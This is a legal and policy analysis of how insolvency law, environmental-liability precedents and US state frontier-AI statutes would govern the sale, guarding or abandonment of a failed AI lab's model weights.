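An American trustee or debtor in possession needs court approval to sell a major asset outside the ordinary course of business. The usual standard comes from *Committee of Equity Security Holders v. Lionel Corporation* (1983). The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Iowa (1997) called *Lionel* the prevailing view and summarised it as requiring the judge to find "a good business reason" from the evidence. Lionel, a toy company in Chapter 11, wanted to sell its stake in a healthy electronics business, mainly because its creditors' committee insisted. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit blocked the sale.

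The Second Circuit listed several things for judges to consider, such as how the price compares with appraisals. It said the most important was perhaps whether the asset was gaining or losing value. The shares Lionel wanted to sell were not losing value, but a model's weights usually are, so a lab will often have a good argument for selling them quickly.

When there are several bidders, American courts look for the "highest or otherwise best" offer. In *In re Bakalis* (1998), a New York bankruptcy court said that a trustee need not automatically accept the highest bid if there are sound business reasons for choosing a lower one. Those reasons can include conditions attached to the higher bid, delay, and doubts about whether the buyer will complete the purchase. They all concern what the estate is likely to receive, so they do not show that a seller may accept less money just to protect the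 public.

### The non-profit cases

American courts have gone further for charities. In *United Healthcare System* (1997), the board of a bankrupt non-profit hospital in Newark chose a buyer that had not offered the most money. The bankruptcy judge rejected the choice, but a federal district court reversed that ruling, holding that the board could take the hospital's charitable mission and public health into account.

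In *HHH Choices Health Plan* (2016), the judge approved the lower of two offers for a non-profit retirement community in New York. The community's board thought that offer was better for the residents, while the creditors' committee wanted the one that would pay creditors more. New York law requires a court approving such a sale to ask whether the terms are fair and whether the sale promotes the non-profit's purposes.

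A bankrupt charity, such as a non-profit foundation selling its shares in a lab, could cite these cases. They are much weaker authority for a commercial lab selling its weights. Section 363(d)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code makes the distinction explicit by preserving state restrictions on transfers by a corporation that is not "a moneyed, business, or commercial corporation". People who lend to a charity know that it exists for a purpose other than profit, while a commercial lab's lenders have no such warning.

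A public benefit company falls in between. In Delaware, it is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A lab's managers could argue that this purpose should influence their choice of bidder. The argument has some force when the managers remain in charge and the offers are close. It would probably fail if creditors objected to a large loss, because the company is still a business and section 363(d)(1) does not protect it. An independent trustee would have even less reason to accept the argument.

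### Selling without a court

A lender can avoid most of these arguments by foreclosing before anyone files for bankruptcy. Under section 9-610 of the Uniform Commercial Code, every aspect of the lender's sale must be commercially reasonable, including the time, the method and the terms. But under section 9-627, a sale is not unreasonable merely because another method or date would have raised more money.

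The lender must notify the company and certain others with recorded interests in the collateral, but it does not have to notify ordinary creditors. In a commercial deal, ten days' notice is normally enough. No judge compares the bids, and no creditors' committee examines the buyer. A company that objects can sue to stop the sale or to claim damages afterwards, but it may have little money for lawyers.

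Aescape, which made AI-controlled massage beds, went through this process in early 2026, as Ostertag (2026) reported in *AI Massage Company Aescape Goes Insolvent With $150M+ in Debt*:

- In December 2025, Silicon Valley Bank declared a default on a loan of at least $11.8 million. Black Stag Lending later bought the loan and lent Aescape more money.
- On 30 January 2026, a new company called Aescape Recovery made the only bid at the foreclosure sale. It offered $16.625 million as a credit bid, which means it paid by cancelling debt instead of handing over cash.
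- On 5 March, substantially all of Aescape's assets passed to Aescape Recovery.
- On 3 April, the old company, now an "assetless shell", entered a liquidation process under state law. It still owed Black Stag about $4.55 million and unsecured creditors about $152.6 million.

The unsecured creditors learned that they were unlikely to receive anything unless someone found more assets. The business continued, and its new owners reported more than 130 deployments.

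Aescape did not have frontier weights, but a lender could use the same process to sell a dangerous model without checking whether the buyer could keep the files secure. The lab's managers could file for bankruptcy before the sale closed, which would trigger the automatic stay and bring the choice of buyer before a judge.

### What makes weights valuable

The amount a lab spent on training is a poor guide to what its weights will sell for. A buyer compares the model with its alternatives, including models that anyone can download free. The weights are valuable if the model can do something the alternatives can't, or can do the same work at lower cost. They are worth more with the software and records needed to run them, and still more if some of the engineers who trained them join the buyer.

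Legal risk lowers the price. Spencer Fane warns that a free-and-clear sale may protect a buyer from liability for the lab's past copyright infringement, but may not protect it if continuing to use the model also infringes copyright. Bidders also cannot be sure that no one has already stolen a copy of the model, which the thief could publish.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, can quickly reduce the value of a closed model's weights. Suppose a closed model would at first earn its buyer $200 million a month more profit than the best open-weight model would, and open-weight developers close that gap at a steady rate over a year. The extra profit would total half of 12 × $200 million, or $1.2 billion.

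If the sale takes six months, the advantage will have fallen to $100 million a month, with six months left. The remaining profit is half of 6 × $100 million, or $300 million, which is a quarter of the original value. A three-month delay reduces the value to $675 million.

The real decline will be less regular. A sudden release could remove most of the advantage in a day, while a model with rare abilities might keep its lead for longer. The estate also pays for storage and security while it waits. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm writing about unusual bankruptcy assets such as bourbon and racehorses, says trustees often accept a discount to sell quickly because of holding costs. A lab's trustee will be under similar pressure, and investigating each bidder's security will delay the sale.

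### Publication and careless buyers

The duty to creditors gives an office-holder a strong reason not to publish valuable weights, because hardly anyone will pay a high price for a file they can download for free. An office-holder who published a model worth $1 billion would lose the creditors roughly that amount and could expect them to sue.

Selling the same file to a careless buyer has no such cost to the creditors, because once the buyer has paid, the estate loses nothing if the buyer ignores its own security rules or publishes the weights. The estate has a financial interest in the buyer's behaviour only if some of the price is still outstanding, for instance because it takes a share of future revenue, which a leak would reduce.

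Some buyers may want to publish the weights. A chipmaker could benefit if more people had a powerful model to run on its chips, and a rival lab might want to destroy a competitor's advantage. If such a buyer offered the most money, the ordinary duty to creditors would favour selling to it, even though the office-holder could not have published the weights for free.

A low price also doesn't mean that a model is harmless. A general-purpose chatbot that open-weight models have overtaken probably adds little danger if its weights leak. But a model that designs pathogens might have almost no lawful market and still be extremely dangerous. Its creditors would lose little if somebody published it, so they would have little financial reason to keep it secret.

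### Two bids for one model

Suppose a failed lab's best model attracts two bids. Bid A is $3.0 billion with no restrictions on what the buyer does with the weights. Bid B is $2.6 billion from a buyer who promises not to publish them and to maintain agreed access controls, and it is certain to close. If the office-holder chooses A and the sale collapses, Bidder B will have bought something else and the weights will be older, so the best remaining offer will be $1.5 billion.

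If *p* is the chance that A closes, A's expected value in billions of dollars is 3.0*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 1.5*p*. This equals 2.6 when *p* is 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 73%.

| Chance that A closes | Expected value of A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.40 billion | B is worth $200 million more |
| 73.3% | $2.60 billion | None |
| 80% | $2.70 billion | A is worth $100 million more |
| 90% | $2.85 billion | A is worth $250 million more |
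| 100% | $3.00 billion | A is worth $400 million more |

If the chance that A will close is below 73%, the office-holder can choose B on price alone and get the restrictions as well. A may fail to close because the bidder hasn't arranged its finance or because a government has the power to block the sale. A law that might stop the sale therefore helps B even before anyone enforces it.

Other terms move the threshold:

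- If A would take six months longer than B, and keeping the lab going costs $25 million a month, the estate spends an extra $150 million whether or not A closes. The threshold rises to about 83%.
- If the A bidder pays a $300 million deposit that it forfeits if it withdraws, the fallback becomes $1.8 billion. The threshold falls to about 67%.

An office-holder should therefore ask A for a deposit before rejecting its bid, and ask what A would pay with the same restrictions as B. If A would pay $2.8 billion, the restrictions cost the creditors much less than the original bids suggested.

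If A's chance of closing is just above 73%, the office-holder can rely on the ordinary margin for judgement in choosing B. Nobody can measure the chance of a sale closing to within a few percentage points, and a court would find it hard to call the choice of B negligent if a reasonable adviser put A's chances at 75% or 80%. Estates Gazette reports a ruling that an error of judgement by receivers is not, on its own, a breach of duty. In the United States, the office-holder would present B as the best offer after allowing for risk.

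When A is very likely to close, the answer depends on whose money is at risk. Suppose that the lab owes $2 billion to a secured lender, that the ordinary creditors would receive anything above that, and that A has a 90% chance of closing. Ignoring costs:

| | Lender's expected recovery | Ordinary creditors' expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Bid A | $1.95 billion | $900 million |
| Bid B | $2.00 billion | $600 million |

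The lender prefers B at any chance below 100%, because it gains nothing from the higher price and loses $500 million if A collapses. An English receiver appointed by that lender could cite *Bell v Long* to justify putting the lender's interest in certainty first. The receiver, who has the narrowest loyalties of any office-holder, might therefore have the best legal ground for choosing the safer buyer. But the Bolton receivers had no rival offer that was both higher and nearly certain, so the argument weakens as A's chances approach 100%. The argument also depends on the size of the debt. If the lab owed the lender $2.8 billion, B would no longer repay it in full, and the lender too would prefer A once its chance of closing passed about 85%.

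An administrator or an American trustee has to consider the ordinary creditors, who would lose $300 million if B won. To choose B, the office-holder would need a better reason than their own concern for public safety. A law might oblige the estate to impose the restrictions, or the affected creditors might agree to them. A government or foundation that wanted B to win could also add money to the bid.

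Creditors have tried to give up money to help a preferred buyer. In 2024, the trustee selling Infowars, Alex Jones's media business, chose a $1.75 million cash bid from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* over a $3.5 million bid. Families whom Jones owed defamation damages had agreed to give up part of their share, which would have left other creditors better off. The judge accepted that the trustee had acted in good faith but refused to approve the sale because he thought a more open auction could have raised more. An office-holder who plans to credit a lab's bidders for a creditor's waiver or a restriction on release would be wise to tell all of them beforehand how much each concession is worth.

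## Do public safety duties come before creditors?

An office-holder who rejects a higher bid for safety reasons has the strongest justification when a law requires the restriction. But obeying the law can cost the estate money, and creditors may argue that this cost should rank with the company's other debts. Courts have often decided this question for polluted land and disused oil wells, which can cost more to make safe than they are worth, but no court has decided it for an AI model.

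### What the order of payment is worth

Suppose a failed lab has $2.0 billion in assets. It owes $1.5 billion to a secured lender and $3.0 billion to unsecured creditors, and a law requires it to spend $100 million guarding a dangerous model. The lender takes its $1.5 billion, which leaves $500 million.

If the duty is only a provable claim, it shares the $500 million with the other unsecured debts, and each is paid at about 16 cents on the dollar. That leaves about $16 million for work that costs $100 million. If the office-holder must meet the duty first, the work is fully funded, and the unsecured creditors get about 13 cents on the dollar.

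The lender loses nothing in either case, because the assets are worth more than its loan. If they were worth only $1.5 billion, it would matter whether the duty ranked as an administration expense or ahead of every creditor:

| Assets | Rank of the duty | Duty receives | Lender receives | Unsecured creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0 billion | Provable claim | $16 million | $1.5 billion | $484 million |
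| $2.0 billion | Administration expense | $100 million | $1.5 billion | $400 million |
| $2.0 billion | Ahead of every creditor | $100 million | $1.5 billion | $400 million |
| $1.5 billion | Provable claim | Nothing | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | Administration expense | Nothing | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | Ahead of every creditor | $100 million | $1.4 billion | Nothing |

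The lender's priority has exceptions. Section 506(c) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee charge a lender for necessary costs that preserve its collateral, and guarding secret weights may qualify. In England, a lender with only a floating charge would bear administration expenses.

### Obeying the law during an American bankruptcy

Section 959(b) of Title 28 of the United States Code requires trustees, debtors in possession and receivers appointed by federal courts to manage and operate property according to valid state law, just as its owner would have to (FindLaw, *28 U.S.C. § 959*).

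A company in Chapter 11 must follow state law even if it lacks the money to comply. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judicial Code 959(b) and the Stay Part II* describes one such company, Wilner Wood, which could not afford to meet Maine's requirements for an air-emissions licence. A bankruptcy court suspended the state's refusal of the licence, but a district court overturned that order because section 959(b) has no exception for companies that find state law burdensome. If a state required certain safeguards for running a model, a lab in Chapter 11 would have to maintain them or stop running the model.

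It is less clear whether the section binds a Chapter 7 trustee who is only holding property until a sale. In a Tennessee metal-products company's bankruptcy, which led to a 1987 appeal (831 F.2d 118), the bankruptcy court held that it did not. A trustee who stores a model's files could similarly argue that this isn't "operating" anything.

The automatic stay does not protect a company from most safety regulators. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code, known as the police-power exception, lets a government bring or continue proceedings to enforce its regulatory laws and enforce any resulting judgment except one for money. A regulator could therefore obtain an order requiring a lab to restore its access controls without the bankruptcy court's permission. It could also have a court set a fine, but would have to collect it through the bankruptcy. The exception covers only governments, so a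 customer with a contractual right to the same access controls could not use it.

### When a duty turns into a debt

The leading U.S. case on this point is the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985). William Kovacs ran a company that operated a hazardous-waste site. In 1979 he settled a lawsuit by accepting a court order to remove waste, stop polluting and pay Ohio $75,000 for harm to wildlife. He did not comply, so the state had a receiver appointed to take over his property and clean up the site. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy.

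In Ohio v. Kovacs, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Kovacs's duty to clean up a hazardous waste site had become a debt, which bankruptcy could cancel. Kovacs could not do the work himself because a receiver controlled the site, and Ohio wanted only money from him.

The Court limited this ruling. It did not hold that bankruptcy cancelled the order against bringing in more waste or causing more pollution. It also said that anyone in possession of the site, including a buyer from the trustee, must obey Ohio's environmental laws. A legal ban on publishing a model's weights resembles the order against further pollution, because the lab can comply by doing nothing. A duty to employ a security team is more like the duty to clean up, because the lab must spend money to comply.

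A duty that costs money to carry out does not always become a debt. In *Apex Oil* (2009), the Seventh Circuit held that bankruptcy had not cancelled an order to clean up pollution, because the statute gave the government no right to demand money instead. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *RCRA Clean-Up Injunction Is Not Dischargeable in Bankruptcy* draws the general rule from that case. A legislature that wanted a lab's security duties to survive bankruptcy could therefore let the regulator order the work but not demand payment in its place.

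### Abandoning dangerous property

Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate. The property then normally goes back to whoever had the right to possess it, which is often the insolvent company. The U.S. Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986).

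Quanta Resources processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey. It had accepted about 470,000 gallons contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic and can cause cancer, and some of the containers were leaking. Its trustee could not sell the New York site and abandoned it, removing the 24-hour guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million making most of the site safe.

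The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". A bankruptcy court that permits abandonment must set conditions that adequately protect the public. The majority relied partly on older cases, including one about barges that blocked a shipping channel, in which the judges distinguished a company's contractual burdens from a duty that Congress places on every shipowner in the public interest.

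According to a footnote, the exception is "a narrow one". It applies to laws that protect the public from "imminent and identifiable harm", and it does not cover speculative or indeterminate future breaches of the law.

Several appeal courts have relied on that footnote:

- In *Smith-Douglass* (1988), the Fourth Circuit let a bankrupt fertiliser company abandon a plant that broke state environmental law. The plant posed no immediate threat, and the company had no money free of its lender's claims. The court said judges should insist on stricter compliance when the estate does have such money.
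- In *L.F. Jennings Oil* (1993), the Tenth Circuit allowed the abandonment of contaminated land in New Mexico, also because there was no immediate danger.

Some bankruptcy judges have read *Midlantic* more strictly. In *Peerless Plating* (1987), a Michigan court held that a trustee must comply with an environmental law before abandoning property. The court allowed exceptions if the law is so onerous that it interferes with the bankruptcy itself, if it is not reasonably designed to protect people from identified hazards, or if the violation is only speculative.

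Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Midlantic*, pointed out that section 554 contains no exception for public safety. He thought that notifying the authorities would usually be enough, because they were better placed than a trustee to make a site safe. He left open a possible exception for a real emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. Notice would help less with model weights, because a thief could copy them before an agency worked out how to take charge of them.

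*Midlantic* did not decide where New York's $2.5 million should rank. Other courts have treated similar costs as administration expenses. The Sixth Circuit did so in the Tennessee case, overruling the bankruptcy court. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the Fifth Circuit gave the same priority to Texas's claim for the cost of plugging a bankrupt company's oil wells.

### Canada

Canadian courts use a three-part test, which the Supreme Court of Canada's *Newfoundland and Labrador v. AbitibiBowater Inc* (2012) set out. A regulatory duty counts as a provable claim only if:

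1. the company owes a debt, liability or obligation to a creditor
2. it incurred that obligation before the insolvency
3. a court can put a monetary value on it.

AbitibiBowater closed its last operation in Newfoundland and Labrador and sought protection from its creditors. The province then ordered it to clean up five industrial sites. The orders did not mention a sum of money, so the court had to decide whether it could value them. The majority said it could if the province was sufficiently certain to do the work itself and claim the cost. It upheld a finding that the orders were the first step towards this, so the province had to share the estate with the other creditors.

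Chief Justice McLachlin disagreed about most of the sites because the province had not set aside money or taken any steps to clean them up, and it could still choose to leave them polluted. Under the majority's test, a government that is clearly ready to step in may get a lower priority than one that is not. If a model were so dangerous that a government was certain to take custody of it, the lab's creditors could cite that certainty to argue that the government was also a creditor.

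The Supreme Court of Canada was stricter with creditors in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), usually called *Redwater* after the oil company involved. The judgment appears in R.M. of Eye Hill's *Book of Authorities of the Applicants*, a set of cases that Saskatchewan municipalities filed in a later oil-company receivership.

When a receiver took over Redwater in 2015, the company owed its bank about C$5.1 million and had 127 wells, pipelines and other facilities, of which 72 were inactive or spent. Alberta law requires oil companies to plug their wells and restore the land. The receiver, Grant Thornton, kept the 17 most productive wells and their equipment, and renounced everything else. The regulator ordered it to make the renounced sites safe.

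Five of the seven judges sided with the regulator. They held that a regulator enforcing a public duty is not a creditor, because cleaning up the sites benefits the public and makes the province no money. They also thought it too uncertain that the regulator would do the cleanup itself and bill for it. The money from selling Redwater's assets therefore had to go towards making the sites safe before any creditor was paid, including the bank.

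The federal bankruptcy statute allows a trustee to give up polluted land. The majority read this as protecting the trustee from paying for the clean-up personally, while leaving the company's estate responsible. Justices Côté and Moldaver thought it freed the estate as well, so that the trustee could sell the valuable assets without spending the proceeds on cleaning up the worthless ones. They would have treated Alberta's orders as provable claims.

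The majority noted that environmental problems affected all of Redwater's substantial assets, so the regulator was not trying to pay for the clean-up with unrelated property. An AI lab's creditors could argue that the lab's office buildings are unrelated to its model, so money from selling them should not pay for guarding it.

### Britain and Australia

Section 178 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* lets an English liquidator "disclaim" onerous property, which ends the company's rights and liabilities in it. In *Celtic Extraction* (1999), reported by Estates Gazette, the liquidator of two waste companies wanted to disclaim their waste-management licences, which carried continuing duties.

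The judge at first instance held that the liquidator could not do so, because protecting the environment should come first. The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. According to the trade publication edie, the court said Parliament would have written an exception into the environmental statute if it had wanted one. An English liquidator could make the same argument about an AI licence unless the law that created the licence ruled out disclaimer. Administrators and receivers could not, because they have no power of disclaimer.

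Scotland's appeal court went the other way in December 2013. Scottish Coal's liquidators wanted to give up several opencast mines, along with licences that required the company to prevent water pollution. The court refused, reversing a judge who had allowed it in July. Section 178 does not apply in Scotland, and the appeal judges found no other power to disclaim the land or the licences. The law firm MFMac stressed in *Liquidators cannot disclaim title to land in Scotland or abandon environmental licences* that the ruling on licences depended on the particular water regulations, so other environmental laws might lead to a different result.

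The Law Society of Scotland's *Heritage regained* pointed out that the decision left unclear how the cost of complying would rank. Mamutse's *Lessons from Scotland* (2020) describes two relevant later cases.

In *Doonin Plant* (2018), a waste company's liquidators had £600,000, but removing the company's illegally dumped waste would cost between £2.3 million and £3.7 million. The judge held that the cost was a liquidation expense, payable before ordinary debts. The regulator was not a creditor, because it could not afford to do the work itself and so there was no real prospect of it billing the company. The judge let the liquidators take their own pay and expenses first, because otherwise nobody might accept the job. He interpreted the British statute in light of a European directive that makes polluters pay, and an AI statute might have nothing similar to guide its interpretation.

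In *Dawson International* (2018), the regulator had not yet issued a notice about the polluted groundwater. The court held that the regulator could claim as a creditor for work it might require later. A regulator that suspects a model is dangerous may therefore be better off issuing a formal order before the lab fails, if it has the power.

In Australia, the Queensland Court of Appeal ruled for the liquidators in *Longley v Chief Executive, Department of Environment and Heritage Protection* (2018). Linc Energy had tested a way of turning coal into gas underground. Before the company failed, the state ordered it to deal with the environmental risks at its site. The liquidators disclaimed the land and the environmental permit under section 568 of the *Corporations Act 2001*. The court held that this also ended the company's duty to comply with the order, so the liquidators did not have to spend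 the estate's money on it.

### Would a dangerous model count?

All these cases began with a statute or a regulator's order. If a lab's duty to guard a model came only from its published policy, its trustee could abandon the files without breaching the kind of law that *Midlantic* covers. A promise to a customer would not stop the trustee either, because it is a contractual burden, like the one the judges distinguished in the barge case. A law that required the lab only to publish a safety policy might not oblige a trustee to spend $100 million on security.

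The law must also bind the person in charge. Alberta's oil statutes expressly include trustees in their definition of a licensee. If an AI statute covered only companies that develop or deploy models, a trustee who was just storing the weights could argue that it did not apply to them.

Proving that model weights are hazardous would be harder than proving the hazard in *Midlantic*. The PCBs there were poisonous regardless of anyone's intent, and inspectors could measure them and see them leaking. Weights on a disk harm nobody until someone uses them, so a trustee would argue that any danger was speculative.

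The best answer is that part of the danger in *Midlantic* came from other people, because removing the guards exposed the sites to intruders, vandalism and fire. Shutting down access controls would similarly expose weights to thieves. A court would be more likely to accept this argument if tests had shown that the model could, for example, help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and if there was evidence that someone was trying to steal it. It would be less likely to accept a general claim that the model was very powerful. The fears that Anthropic and OpenAI employees described to Mills would do little to persuade a court without supporting test results.

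*Midlantic* did not specify who must prove the danger. A trustee who wants to abandon property normally has to show that it is burdensome or nearly worthless. In practice, a regulator that objected would have to produce evidence of the hazard. Most of that evidence would be inside the lab, and the researchers who could explain it might already have left. *Redwater* was easier for the regulator because the receiver and the bank had to show that Alberta's rules conflicted with federal bankruptcy law.

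A trustee would rarely try to abandon a frontier lab's best model, because they would want to sell it. *Midlantic* would matter more for an old model with a dangerous specialist ability and no lawful buyers. Even then, the trustee could delete the model, which would cost far less than removing Quanta's toxic oil, provided someone can find all the copies.

For a valuable model, the main cost of a safety law is likely to be a lower sale price. Suppose the lab in the earlier example could sell its best model for $1 billion without restrictions, but for only $700 million to the buyers the law allows. The creditors would lose $300 million, but the office-holder would have spent nothing, so there would be no expense to rank. The creditors could not ask the court to put the restriction behind their claims. They would have to argue that it did not apply to the sale, or that bankruptcy law overrode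 it.

### The creditors' objection

Creditors object that they end up paying for harm they did not cause. The majority in *AbitibiBowater* said that if a company must comply in full with a clean-up order that is really a claim for money, "polluter-pay" becomes "third-party-pay". Rehnquist, dissenting in *Midlantic*, similarly thought that New York and New Jersey were partly trying to protect their own budgets, and that the majority had moved the states ahead of other creditors without Congress's permission.

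Lenders may also charge more or refuse to lend. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Weighs In on Receivers Obligations for Orphan Wells* warned that *Redwater* could make it much harder for oil and gas companies to borrow from major banks.

In the earlier example with assets of $1.5 billion, a duty that ranks ahead of everyone costs the lender $100 million if the lab fails. If the lab has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the lender's expected loss is $10 million a year. The lender would need about two-thirds of a percentage point more interest on its $1.5 billion loan to offset this. It would probably ask for more if it could not tell how large the duty might become, or if a regulator could impose the duty after the loan was made.

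The main reply is that lenders can take known duties into account. When Redwater's bank lent to the company in 2013, it knew about the duty to plug the wells. If the bank had been able to collect first, it would have earned interest from a business that left part of its costs to the public. The judges in *Dawson* and *Doonin* also worried that companies could otherwise escape the cost of their pollution by becoming insolvent.

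This reply is weaker for AI because a lab's lender may not know what a model will be able to do until after financing its training, whereas an oil company's lender can count the wells and estimate the cost of plugging them. The case for putting safety first is therefore strongest when the law defines the duty in advance and the lender can estimate its cost.

Priority also doesn't help if the company has no money left. *After Redwater, Environmental Cleanup Risks Remain* (Dyer, Ragan and Shaffer, 2019) warned that Alberta's taxpayers could still have to pay for clean-ups, even with the regulator first in line. Alberta had tried to prevent this by requiring a deposit from any company whose liabilities became too large compared with its assets. But Redwater never paid a deposit, because its rating on this measure fell below the required level only after the receiver had taken over.

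## Which AI, export and investment laws follow the weights to a buyer?

A safety duty can take priority over creditors' claims only if a law imposes it on whoever has the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. These laws regulate the company that trained a model. Export controls apply to the model's files and foreign-investment laws apply to the deal, so a sale that one law doesn't cover may still fall under another.

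### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year.

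The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has the same definitions. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same revenue test but defines a frontier developer as "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model". A lab that had stopped training might argue that it no longer fits this present-tense definition, but the argument looks weak because the Act also regulates how developers store and deploy finished models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, with many of the duties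 starting in 2028.

Under all three laws, a frontier developer of any size must:

- publish a short report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model
- report critical safety incidents to the state
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, but the laws set no minimum security standard. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit.

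The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

An insolvent lab is still a frontier developer because it trained its model. The laws do not mention trustees, receivers or administrators, but these people act for a company that the laws cover. As with other state laws, an American trustee who only stores the weights could argue that the duties do not apply.

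### Would these laws stop a sale?

None of the three laws forbids a lab from publishing its weights or selling them to a careless buyer. The duty to comply with a published framework comes closest to such a ban. If a large lab's framework rules out releasing the weights of a model with certain abilities, releasing them would break the law.

But the lab can change its framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The laws set no standard for the justification. An office-holder could remove the restriction, sell the weights the next day and explain the change publicly three weeks later.

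The penalties would not deter much either. In the earlier example of two bids for one model, the unrestricted bid was $400 million higher, or 400 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. In the United States, the need for court approval may matter more than the penalties, since a judge is unlikely to approve a sale that openly breaks state law.

Selling an unreleased model could trigger the duty to publish a report on it, because "deploying" a model includes making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and a buyer of the weights can do all three. A large lab would have to summarise its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks, although it could redact trade secrets and security details.

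An exception covers giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so an office-holder could let bidders test a model without publishing anything. A buyer that planned to continue training the model might also qualify.

The duty to report critical safety incidents covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied the weights during a sale and had not yet used them, the lab would usually not have to tell the state. An earlier version of New York's bill covered theft of weights even if nobody had been hurt, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

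### Buyers that have never trained a frontier model

Under the ordinary meaning of these definitions, a company that buys a frontier model without having trained one is not a frontier developer. It therefore cannot be a large frontier developer either, whatever its revenue.

| Buyer | Frontier developer? | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival lab with $2 billion in revenue and its own frontier model | Yes, because of its own model | Yes |
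| A chipmaker with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model | No | No |
| An investment fund's new company, set up to hold the weights | No | No |
| A company that buys the lab's shares instead of its weights | The lab still is | The lab is, if the whole group's revenue exceeds $500 million |

A rival lab's framework must cover its own frontier models, probably including any it bought. The chipmaker and the fund would need no framework, and they could run the model, sell copies or publish the weights without filing a transparency report. If the insolvent lab's safety staff moved to the chipmaker, they would lose the special protection that California and Illinois give to frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic risks.

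The law is less clear if the buyer retrains the model. Suppose the lab used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the buyer fine-tunes the result with another 10²⁴. The new version is a frontier model because its total includes the original training. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this buyer has used 1% of the 10²⁶ threshold.

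A regulator could reply that the laws count the original training run towards the total, so the whole amount applies to anyone who continues the training. The wording better supports the buyer, but a court might still prefer the regulator's reading, because otherwise a sale and a few days of fine-tuning would leave a dangerous model with no regulated developer.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the three states' laws reach developers anywhere whose models are accessible to users in those states. But New York's Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A buyer that ran a model privately in Texas would fall outside the Act, even if it counted as a developer. New York and Illinois also limit "person" to non-governmental bodies, so their laws would not cover a government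 that bought the weights.

### Labs and buyers with little revenue

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a lab does not stop being a large frontier developer on the day it fails. Suppose a lab earned $900 million in 2026 and closes in April 2027, after earning another $250 million. It remains a large frontier developer until the end of 2027, which is long enough to complete most sales. It drops below the threshold on 1 January 2028. Illinois's framework and audit duties start that day, so they would never apply to this lab.

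A slow liquidation is therefore a bigger problem than a quick sale. If nobody buys the model in 2027, the estate may still have it in 2028, when the lab no longer has to follow its framework.

A lab that spends heavily on research before selling anything might never qualify as large. It would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it could not face civil penalties if it failed to.

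A newly formed buyer also starts with no revenue of its own, but the definition adds the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. An investment fund that controlled businesses earning $600 million could not avoid the threshold by putting the weights in an empty company. But counting affiliates' revenue would help a regulator only if the new company had trained a frontier model.

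### New York's transfer clause

The original RAISE bill, which New York's legislature sent to the governor, covered buyers. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient would become the large developer and take on its duties.

The 2026 amendments repealed the whole article, including this clause, and the replacement has no such rule. It also omits the earlier ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have given an office-holder a legal reason to refuse a dangerous sale.

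The amendments also made it easier for a failing lab to fall outside the law. The earlier text defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amendments replaced this test with the revenue threshold. A lab that had met the spending test would still meet it after losing customers, but its revenue could fall below the new threshold.

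Even the original clause would have missed some sales. An office-holder who sold non-exclusive copies to several buyers would not have transferred full rights to any of them. If copyright does not protect weights, lawyers could also have disputed what "full intellectual property rights" in a model meant.

New York kept one rule about changes of ownership. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Illinois has a similar rule that takes effect in January 2027, but California has none.

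It is unclear whether a new owner must file. Both laws require large frontier developers to file, but they also allow a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model". A state could argue that the penalty covers an ordinary buyer, and the buyer could reply that it cannot be punished for not filing a statement required only of developers. Either way, officials can use the statement to learn who owns the model but not to reject the owner.

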